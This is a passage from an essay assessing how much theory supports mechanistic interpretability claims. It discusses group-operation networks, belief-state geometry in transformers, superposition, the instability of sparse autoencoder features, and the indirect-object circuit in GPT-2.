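"A Toy Model of Universality: Reverse Engineering How Networks Learn Group Operations" proposed that a network turns its two inputs, a and b, into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

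Stander and colleagues explained such networks differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A coset is a set of elements that share a property, such as all the rearrangements that move the top card to third place. If one rearrangement moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. A network can combine several such facts to identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

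Chughtai and colleagues found that the network's weights concentrate on a few of the representations that group theory describes. Stander and colleagues found this too, but argued that the coset account explains it equally well. They then looked for matrix multiplication, which would distinguish the two accounts, and found it only for the simplest representation, where each matrix is the number 1 or −1. This is good evidence against the original account of the networks they studied, though other networks might work differently. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues offered a fuller description that took a step towards unifying the two accounts. They used it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of many networks, which they had not managed to do with the earlier explanations alone.

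The group theory these researchers used was correct and relevant to the task, and it helped them decide where to look. But it supported both accounts almost equally, so they could not use it to choose between them. The later section on non-uniqueness discusses this problem in general.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Nanda's team found a pattern and then explained it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead worked out what pattern a network's activations should contain before they looked for it. They derived the pattern from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that scientists developed to study chaotic systems.

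The networks' training sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One of these models, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter for its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

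Somebody who knows these rules but sees only the letters cannot be sure which state the model is in. The best they can do is to keep a probability for each state and revise it after every letter. Let η be the list of three probabilities, and T(x) the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another while emitting letter x. The revised list, by Bayes' rule, is

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

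If all three states start out equally likely, seeing an A changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B comes next, they become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Each such list, or belief state, corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three letters moves the points in a different way. The set of all possible belief states therefore consists of three distorted copies of itself, each containing three smaller copies, and so on without end, which makes the set a fractal.

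Two texts that lead to different belief states also lead to different predictions about what may follow, so a perfect predictor must distinguish them. For recurrent networks, which pass a single internal state from each token to the next, this is a theorem. Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for transformers, whose information can be spread over many layers. They also had to assume that a linear calculation could recover the belief states from the activations, which the theory does not imply. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing belief states linearly.

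### Finding the fractal

The network had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the map that best predicted belief states from activations. When they applied it to the final layer, the fractal appeared. The map has only 195 adjustable numbers, while there are more than 88,000 possible sequences of up to ten letters, so the regression had little capacity to produce the pattern by itself.

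They also fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data as a control, and it still worked on the other 80 per cent. In another control, they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, and the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

The fractal in the final layer might simply have been the network's output in a different form, since the network outputs probabilities for the next letter, and in Mess3 these are enough to work out the belief state. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect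 match), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

This counts against the simpler explanation, but no single layer contained the full pattern. It appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. A longer vector gives the regression more variables to fit with, and no component of the network receives that vector as an input. Shai and colleagues also say they did not test whether the network uses the pattern to update its beliefs. The 2024 experiments therefore showed only that the predicted information was present, which is the weakest of the three readings of "the model computes Texas".

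### How attention gets close to Bayes' rule

Updating a belief after every letter is a sequential process, and a single attention layer handles all the letters at once. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what such a layer could do instead. They trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and found a second fractal, different from the first, in the activations between the attention head and the MLP. They explained it with a simplified version of Bayes' rule, in which the network adds up a separate correction for each letter as if the others had not occurred:

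estimate = π + Σ [P(current state | letter at s) − π]

Here π contains the probabilities of the states before any letters are observed. A letter gives less information about the current state the further back it is. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the letter's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55, so the correction from a letter three steps back should be 0.55³, or about 0.17, of its original size. The attention weights in the trained network fell at about this rate.

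Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed this rate in the weights before they adopted the equation, so the match is weak evidence for it. The equation's further predictions are better evidence. For example, it implies that all the vectors the head copies for a given letter point in the same direction, and they did.

The most impressive prediction concerns values of x above one third. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, because the process tends to leave whatever state it is in. A letter one step back is evidence against its state, a letter two steps back is evidence for it, and the sign keeps alternating with distance. Attention weights are always positive, so one head cannot represent both kinds of correction. The network should therefore need two heads, one for odd distances and one for even. Networks with one head performed worse and had incomplete patterns, while networks with two heads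 matched the equation. This prediction about how the network computes needs both the theory of the task and the design of the network.

However, the account fits best when the letters are only moderately informative about the states, and gradually less well outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no equation for how the MLP turns the simplified estimates into nearly correct ones.

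### Several hidden processes at once

Belief states soon become unmanageable as tasks get larger. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 dimensions. A network could save space by keeping a separate belief about each process, which takes two dimensions each, or ten in all. When the processes are independent, the two representations contain the same information, and the theory of prediction does not favour either.

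Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks use one combined belief or separate ones. They combined five such processes into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the five parts. They then counted the dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. The expected number was 135 for a combined belief and 10 for separate ones, and they found 11. A wider network, which had ample room for the combined belief, gave similar results.

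Replacing some of the tokens with random ones makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so keeping separate beliefs loses information and makes predictions worse. Even so, networks trained on this data first settled on about ten dimensions, and those trained on noisier data later used more. This initial preference for fewer dimensions must come from the way networks learn, so explaining it requires a theory of training as well as a theory of the task.

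### Ordinary language

The theory of belief states also covers English in principle, because any source of text is equivalent to a hidden Markov model with possibly infinitely many states. But nobody can list the hidden states of English, and without them researchers cannot use the theory to work out which fractal to look for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes more generally that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example. A belief about all the hidden states of English would also need far more dimensions than a residual stream has, so networks must compress it, and the theory does not determine how.

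Even a complete theory of English might not settle whether the network in the Dallas example uses the state to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". The theory would probably imply that a good predictor must distinguish cities in Texas from cities in Georgia, because different text tends to follow them. That would make it more likely that the activations contain information about the state. But a network could contain this information and still go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

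Two studies from 2026 tried to get closer to real text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden process to otherwise ordinary writing. A language model produced 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction had a 5 per cent chance of switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could therefore calculate the ideal probability that each direction was active at any point, and trained a smaller model on the documents to see whether it would learn similar probabilities.

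A linear map recovered the ideal beliefs from the smaller model's activations with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, the R² was 0.41 for a control model whose training texts had switched between the eight directions at random, without a ring. Most of the result therefore came from recognising the style of the recent text, and at most a small part from knowing the ring. The average activations for the eight directions gave better evidence. Jerpelea noticed that these could form a ring just because the activations still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and so used only the text before the first switch and compared all 2,520 possible orders of the eight directions around a ring. The true order fitted best in the main model and was unremarkable in the controls.

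Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief geometries in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on real text, for which nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Grouping these features gave 13 clusters whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with four corners. If the position within such a shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the cluster does. Five clusters met this criterion in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled clusters did, going by the figures in the results table, although the table's caption reports that one passed.

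Steering changed the text in the expected way most often in one cluster, whose corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person. But its score was 0.42, and a random cluster reached 0.36. This cluster passed the prediction test only near the corners of the triangle and failed in the middle, where the model would be uncertain and a belief should be most useful. Levinson could not label enough corners reliably to run the steering test on the other four clusters that passed a prediction test. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require texts with known values of the hidden variable, which researchers do not yet have.

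## Working assumptions and proposed theories of trained networks

The theory of belief states gives little guidance for real text, so researchers who study large language models rely on more general assumptions about how training organises a network. Five are common:

1. Features are the basic units of a network's computation.
2. A network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. This is the linear representation hypothesis.
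3. A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is the superposition hypothesis.
4. Weights connect features into circuits, which carry out the network's computations.
5. Networks that learn similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. Researchers call this universality.

If these assumptions had strong evidence of their own, they might do for claims about circuits what Nernst's equation did for the sodium hypothesis.

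### Features as directions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the linear representation hypothesis as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the network's vector for a text x, and M is the number of features. Each aᵢ is the direction of one feature, such as "mentions cats", and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in the text.

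The equation alone rules out almost nothing, because anyone can write a vector as a sum of other vectors in endless ways. Peng and colleagues add two conditions. Each text has at most K features, where K is much smaller than M, and the directions differ enough for the vector to determine the strengths. They prove that if such a list of features exists, and the features occur in varied enough combinations, no other list can describe every vector exactly with fewer features per text. Under the same conditions, a list with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many for some texts.

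To see why, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. This saves a word when they describe both, but to describe a tree on its own, they need a second invented word that cancels the sidewalk. The theorem assumes the hypothesis, so it is not evidence that networks work this way.

There is plenty of evidence that directions matter. Linear probes recover many properties from activations, and adding a direction often changes a model's text in the expected way. The best evidence against one direction per feature is that models represent some features as points on a circle. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year this way. Their interventions suggested that some models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. The networks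 that learned modular addition also used circles. A circle takes up two directions, and neither alone represents a day or a number.

A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that features occupy small subspaces, and that a single direction is just the simplest case. But this makes the hypothesis harder to test. Sharkey (2025) points out in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that researchers have no general way to tell where a multidimensional feature starts and stops. Without one, they could describe almost any pattern as a single feature with enough dimensions.

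### More features than dimensions

Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature a neuron of its own. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do learn to store features this way. One of their networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

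output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the five directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were rarely active, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length one and a single feature is active with strength 1, each neighbour gets a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two get −0.81. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 removes the false readings and leaves the right feature at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so both disappear. The feature between them has a reading of 0.31, although it is absent. The scheme only works if such combinations are rare.

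Large networks have far more room for features than the small ones Elhage and colleagues studied. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so many features can overlap with little interference. This makes superposition possible in a language model, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features like the one they had for their small networks, whose features they chose themselves.

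### Features that change from run to run

Researchers usually look for features in language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder calculates

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is an activation vector and σ sets most of the entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that ĥ is as close to h as possible. Each column of W_dec is then the direction of one candidate feature, and the set of columns is called a dictionary. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so finding 131,072 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is not in itself evidence of superposition.

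If a network has a definite list of features, different autoencoders should find many of the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B by changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) did the same on GPT-2 with 96 autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data on Gemma-2-2B. Peng and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the choice of texts, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

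| Network | What differed between autoencoders | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | random seed | 30% |
| GPT-2 | random seed | 52% in nearly every run, 10% in almost none |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens instead of 500 million | 29% |
| Embedding models | dictionary size, from 4,096 up to 131,072 | 69–73% in every larger dictionary |
| Embedding models | training texts | 26–59% |

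These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies matched directions differently. Gerasimov et al. and Peng et al. counted two directions as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose also took the encoder's weights into account. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

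The last row is the best evidence here for superposition. The autoencoders in that comparison had 16,384 directions each. Even if only 26 per cent of these recur, that is about 4,260 directions, more than the 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions of the embedding models' vectors. Groups of similar texts could also produce recurring directions, without each one being a separate variable in the network. Peng and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they sorted the vectors into more clusters, every cluster became narrower, whereas larger dictionaries kept about as many broad features as small ones.

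More training reduces the instability, but in the GPT-2 experiments about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older type had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but its reconstructions accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main type. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but their proof relies on the disputed assumption that there is a single best set of features to find.

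### Subspaces that stay the same

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contributed little. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to details of spelling or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader topics.

One suggestion is that autoencoders trained from different seeds often find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. The data had 32 dimensions and was built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A direction learned for one of the 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, because many different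 sets of directions can describe the same plane.

In GPT-2, the subspaces spanned by the unstable features were similar across seeds. But their effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal, so the match is less surprising than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example does not prove that all unstable features arise this way.

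It is therefore still unclear what the unit of explanation should be. Some features may be single directions, while others may be arbitrary directions within a subspace, in which case the subspace is the real unit. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, and the results on seeds are a good reason to do so.

### When the instrument assumes the answer

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation vector as a sum of a few directions, however the network represents information. If the activations contain Engels's circle of weekdays, the autoencoder has to approximate it with separate directions, perhaps one for each day. A researcher who looks only at the dictionary may then see seven ordinary linear features.

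An autoencoder searches for sparse directions in any data, and people can find a plausible label for many of them, even in untrained networks. It may therefore find a readable dictionary even if the linear representation hypothesis is false, which weakens the dictionary as evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose that the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and that an autoencoder would find a readable dictionary with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Finding one would then multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.6. If the chance of finding one under a false hypothesis were 0.1 instead, the same result would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 0.9.

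Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp did not have this problem, because it recorded the current whether or not sodium carried it. The reversal potential could therefore have shifted by a different amount than the sodium hypothesis predicted.

Peng and colleagues come closer to such a test because their predictions could have failed. Most directions in the smaller dictionaries survived as dictionaries grew, although many researchers had expected broad features to break up into narrower ones. The theory also implied that a broad feature lost in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a large one, and this happened with a feature for words that begin with "a". However, the feature was no longer lost when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries to use more features per text, so the temporary loss may have been an effect of the settings.

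Their comparison with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, is less convincing because that method does not look for sparse features. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched across different training texts, far fewer than for the autoencoders. A better comparison would run sparse autoencoders on artificial vectors with similar overall statistics but no underlying list of features. If the resulting dictionaries matched nearly as often, the matching would be a property of sparse autoencoders.

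### Circuits and whether they recur

Researchers have good evidence that circuits exist in small networks, such as the two-head circuit that continues the sequence A B C A B with C. In large models they often build circuits from the features that an autoencoder finds, so any doubt about those features also applies to the circuits. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the average probability that a feature would reappear in another run was about 0.75. If a circuit contained ten such features and they reappeared independently, the probability that all ten would reappear would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. If each feature's probability were 0.95 instead, the result would be about 0.60. Features in a real circuit are not independent, but the example shows why it is worth checking their stability before describing a circuit in detail.

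Sharkey also notes that researchers do not agree on what it means for one representation to spread across several layers or attention heads. They have different partial solutions for layers and for heads, and these do not fit together. A circuit diagram with a separate box for each layer may therefore show a single step as several.

Universality would help most with claims about specific circuits. If researchers had found a circuit in 19 out of 20 similar models, they would have good reason to expect it in the next one. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. By contrast, Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The overall algorithms stayed fairly consistent, while the components that carried them out changed.

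That counts in favor of claims about algorithms and against claims about particular heads or neurons. It does not show that universality holds for every task. Networks can learn modular addition by either the clock or the pizza method, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that chance differences in training can lead networks to different internal mechanisms.

### What the assumptions add to a claim about Texas

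Suppose a researcher claims that a model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step in getting from "Dallas" to "Austin". The linear representation hypothesis does little to help this claim when judged by the four conditions for sound borrowed support.

It has some independent support from small networks and probes, but much of the other evidence comes from autoencoders designed on the assumption that it is true. It probably applies to many features of large language models, though the circles suggest that it does not apply to all of them. Researchers have only begun to compare its serious rivals, which include subspaces and curved arrangements.

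The main weakness is that the hypothesis hardly bears on the claim. A model could store "Texas" as a direction whether it works out the answer in two steps or goes straight to "Austin" and represents the state for some other purpose. Suppose the two-step mechanism has a probability of 0.55 if the hypothesis is true and 0.50 if it is false. Even if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, the borrowed support is only 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.50), or 0.045. Superposition has the same weakness, because a network that stores more features than it has dimensions could take either route from Dallas to Austin.

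The assumptions do more to justify researchers' methods. If a model represents "Texas" as a direction in its activations, changing the activations along that direction is a sensible way to test what the model does with the concept. Meselson and Stahl relied on the theory of the centrifuge in a similar way, but they had checked their method on viral DNA. Interpretability researchers can't check an autoencoder this way because they have no language model with a known list of features.

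### Analogies with the brain

Many of these assumptions came from research on brains. According to Sharkey, the idea that many neurons jointly represent something came from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which uses networks of simple units to study the mind. He traces many of the methods to the same fields. Neuroscientists have long silenced parts of the brain by cooling or burning them, and in the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed a method for finding sparse features.

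The analogy with neuroscience could have helped interpretability researchers recognise a problem earlier. Neuroscientists had reported neurons with "mixed selectivity", which respond to several unrelated things, since perhaps 1998, but interpretability researchers began to emphasise the same problem in artificial networks only in 2018. Hu and colleagues describe a related finding from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it.

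However, these analogies provide only modest support by the standard that Slater's proposal failed. The evidence from brains is independent of language models, but it is unclear which findings carry over. A transformer passes activations forward through a fixed series of layers, whereas brains have many feedback loops, and the two learn differently. The evidence also supports only the general conclusion that information may be spread over many neurons, and does not favour single directions over subspaces. Neuroscientists have explained behaviour in terms of single cells, populations of cells and changing patterns of activity, so their field has no single settled theory to borrow.

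Interpretability researchers can strengthen such an analogy by testing a specific prediction from neuroscience on a network. Most of the support then comes from the test.

### A paradigm in crisis, or none yet

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and standards that a scientific field shares. In his account, researchers solve problems within a paradigm until too many unsolved problems build up and researchers start to question its foundations. People often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have a shared paradigm.

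Sharkey disagrees, and thinks the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience, and has gone through two smaller "waves" within it. Researchers first studied single neurons, then turned to superposition and sparse dictionaries from about 2022. He believes this second approach is now in crisis. Its unsolved problems include the lack of a good definition of a feature and the tendency of features to split in larger dictionaries. In his view, the decisive evidence against it came in a 2025 report by Lewis Smith and colleagues, who found that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did.

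One commenter on Sharkey's post replies that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mean that the field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm. Sharkey allows that the label may be right if one regards the field as a branch of machine learning. The disagreement is largely about words, and neither side claims there is a well-tested theory of how networks compute. Researchers can share concepts and methods without a theory that makes any particular circuit more probable.

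Sharkey's tentative alternative is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. As a simple example, suppose that a weight matrix has two parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

For an input x, the second part contributes u₂(v₂ᵀx). If v₂ᵀx is zero, deleting that part doesn't affect the output for x. The method aims to split the original weights into parts that add up to them and are as simple as possible, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Sharkey calls these parts mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one of them.

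Adam Shai, who led the work on belief states, doubts that parameter decomposition is so different from activation-based approaches. When he replaced parameters with activations throughout Sharkey's argument, it read almost as well. One could equally define a mechanism as a circuit of directions in activation space, and then define features in terms of mechanisms. Sharkey replies that he never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. He expects it to keep most of the existing ideas while making terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

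Shai is right that a new definition of "feature" does not require a new method. But the requirement that the parts add up to the weights is a real difference, because researchers know the weights exactly and can check the sum. The constraint is weak, since infinitely many sets of parts have the same sum. Researchers choose among these sets by preferring simple parts that are rarely needed, and nobody has independent evidence that the computations in networks divide up in this way. Sharkey also says that the methods are not yet reliable or scalable enough to show that they solve the problems he lists.

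Artificial networks are very easy to experiment on, so Shai also regards researchers' limited progress so far as weak evidence that the framework from neuroscience is wrong. Sharkey thinks the right framework may be closer to current ideas than Shai believes.

### A mechanics of learning

Jamie Simon and colleagues, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect the missing theory to come from studying training, and they call it learning mechanics. It would start from the network's architecture, data, loss function and weight-update rule, all of which researchers know exactly for a given training run. They liken learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

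Some simple networks already have exact solutions. Consider one that multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and has to learn to multiply by s. Let a = uv be the strength it has reached so far. If the two weights start out small and equal, and the learning steps are small,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

At first a grows slowly because it is close to zero. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, it reaches half of s after about 3.5 units of time if s is 1, and after about 1.3 if s is 3. In larger networks of this kind, under suitable starting conditions, each pattern in the data follows a similar curve. The theory therefore predicts that learning improves suddenly as each pattern is learned, starting with the strongest.

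For realistic networks, researchers mostly have laws about overall quantities. They can predict a language model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and the computation used to train it. They can also find good training settings on a small network and transfer them to a large one. In many networks, the steepest curvature of the loss rises during training to about 2/η, where η is the size of the learning step, and then stays close to that value. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance grows if c is above 2/η.

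None of these laws predicts a circuit, and Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics mainly seeks to describe coarse averages. Nernst's equation also describes bulk quantities, but it still supported the sodium hypothesis because that hypothesis implied a particular voltage. A theory of training could help interpretability in the same way if one account of a circuit implied, for example, that the circuit should form before another one. So far, though, researchers have usually discovered such facts by observing training. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed that circuits of the A B C A B kind appear abruptly early in training, but they had not predicted it from a theory.

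Biderman and colleagues also think a science of AI has to study training, and that the field is still far from a scientific theory. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training finishes, much as Darwin predicted the existence of an unknown moth. He saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and reasoned that a moth with an equally long tongue must pollinate it. Biologists found the moth more than forty years later. Nobody can yet predict a circuit in a large language model with that confidence before looking for it.

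Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call for general principles for a different reason. They note that the rival accounts of networks that learn group operations both looked valid, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them. They propose judging explanations by several virtues, including an explanation's probability given background theory and whether it appeals to general laws. A general law, such as "all gases expand when heated at constant pressure", is more than an accidental regularity, such as "everyone on this school board is bald". They find that current methods neglect simplicity and general laws.

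This account usefully describes what is missing, but it calls for laws without providing any. An explanation that appeals to a universal principle of neural networks gains support only if there is evidence for the principle. Otherwise, the uncertainty about the principle carries over to the explanation.

### Doing without a general theory

Biologists have established many mechanisms without a general theory of living things. Hodgkin and Huxley relied on local knowledge, such as what choline does to an axon, and Racker and Stoeckenius relied on knowing which protein pumps protons. Interpretability researchers could build similar knowledge about attention heads, common circuits and how their instruments fail.

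This is a strong argument against waiting for a single theory of neural networks, but a weaker one against theory altogether, because the biologists also used well-tested physics and chemistry. Interpretability researchers can rely on the exact arithmetic of a network, but they can infer much less from it about which variables the network's activations represent. They also have few components whose roles are as well established as those of the parts Racker and Stoeckenius used to build their vesicles.

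The history of flight can be used to argue for or against the need for theory. Biderman and colleagues cite it in favor of theory, because aircraft design became predictable only after modern aerodynamics developed. But the Wright brothers had already flown, using lift and drag data they had measured in a wind tunnel. Their measurements were enough to build a working aircraft, although they did not explain how a wing produces lift.

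Some interpretability researchers would be content with the equivalent of those tables. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, favours a pragmatic approach that judges methods by how well they work on real models, even if the understanding behind them is partial. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change. An advantage of the pragmatic approach is that it exposes methods that produce attractive explanations but do not help with anything, as Smith and colleagues' comparison of autoencoders with simple probes did.

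A method can be useful even if its account of the mechanism is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues trained one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B on 5 million tokens and another on 500 million. The first preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the second, although only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched features in the second. Someone who only wants to reconstruct activations could use either, but anyone who claims that a direction in one autoencoder's dictionary is the model's own representation of "Texas" needs a reason to trust that dictionary over the other.

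## What interventions show without a background theory

Researchers who don't trust any theory of features can still alter any activation in a network, run it again on the same prompt to see what changes, and repeat this thousands of times. No physiologist can do that with a brain. Perhaps experiments are therefore enough, and interpretability doesn't need an equivalent of Nernst's equation. Two of the best-known circuits in language models show how much such experiments can reveal.

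### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a criterion that philosophers call mutual manipulability, which requires paired experiments, one on the part and one on the whole. Craver relied on James Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention, which Woodward designed for causes separate from their effects. But nobody can change a whole without directly changing some of its parts, so critics objected that no experiment could meet the criterion.

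Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich published a revised version in 2021. Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, explains it with a worm that turns when something touches its head. To establish that a certain neuron is part of the mechanism, it is enough to show that:

1. silencing the neuron while touching the head prevents or alters the turn;
2. stimulating the neuron makes the worm turn;
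3. the neuron fires when a touch makes the worm turn;
4. the firing in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the firing in the third.

Without the fourth condition, someone could force the neuron to fire far faster than it ever does naturally and count the resulting turn as evidence.

Neuroscientists find this condition hard to meet. Aizawa describes an experiment in which researchers wanted to stimulate one type of cell in monkeys' brains but could only stimulate a cluster of cells that they hoped were mostly of that type. Artificial neural networks are close to an ideal case for Craver's approach because a researcher can set an activation to exactly the value it had on another prompt.

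In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa objects that people often know what belongs to a mechanism without such experiments. Nobody tests whether pistons or the fuzzy dice hanging from the mirror help to drive a car, because we already know enough about engines to tell that the pistons do and the dice don't.

This objection does not make interventions less useful on networks, where researchers rarely have such knowledge, but it does suggest what those researchers may be missing. Removing a car's pistons stops it, and so does draining its fuel. Someone who knew nothing about engines would learn from these experiments that the car needs both pistons and fuel, but not what either one does.

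### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, a sentence might begin by mentioning that Mary and John went shopping and end with "John gave a drink to". The next word should then be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

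They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where "name mover" heads copy a name to the output. The information makes the name mover heads less likely to copy "John".

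Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's contribution along one route with its contribution from a similar sentence that contained three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. Three heads stood out as directly increasing this difference. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's output-value product. In over 95 per cent of cases, the name itself was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

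Their most informative experiment tested whether the earlier heads pass on the name "John" or the position where it first appeared, two hypotheses that predicted different results. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the heads that receive the information. When they changed the name but kept the position, the effect was less than 8 per cent as large.

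Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict what would make the model fail. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the proportion of wrong choices from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while with an extra sentence about John it was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

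### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues deleted all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally contribute little, had started to copy the name instead. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit.

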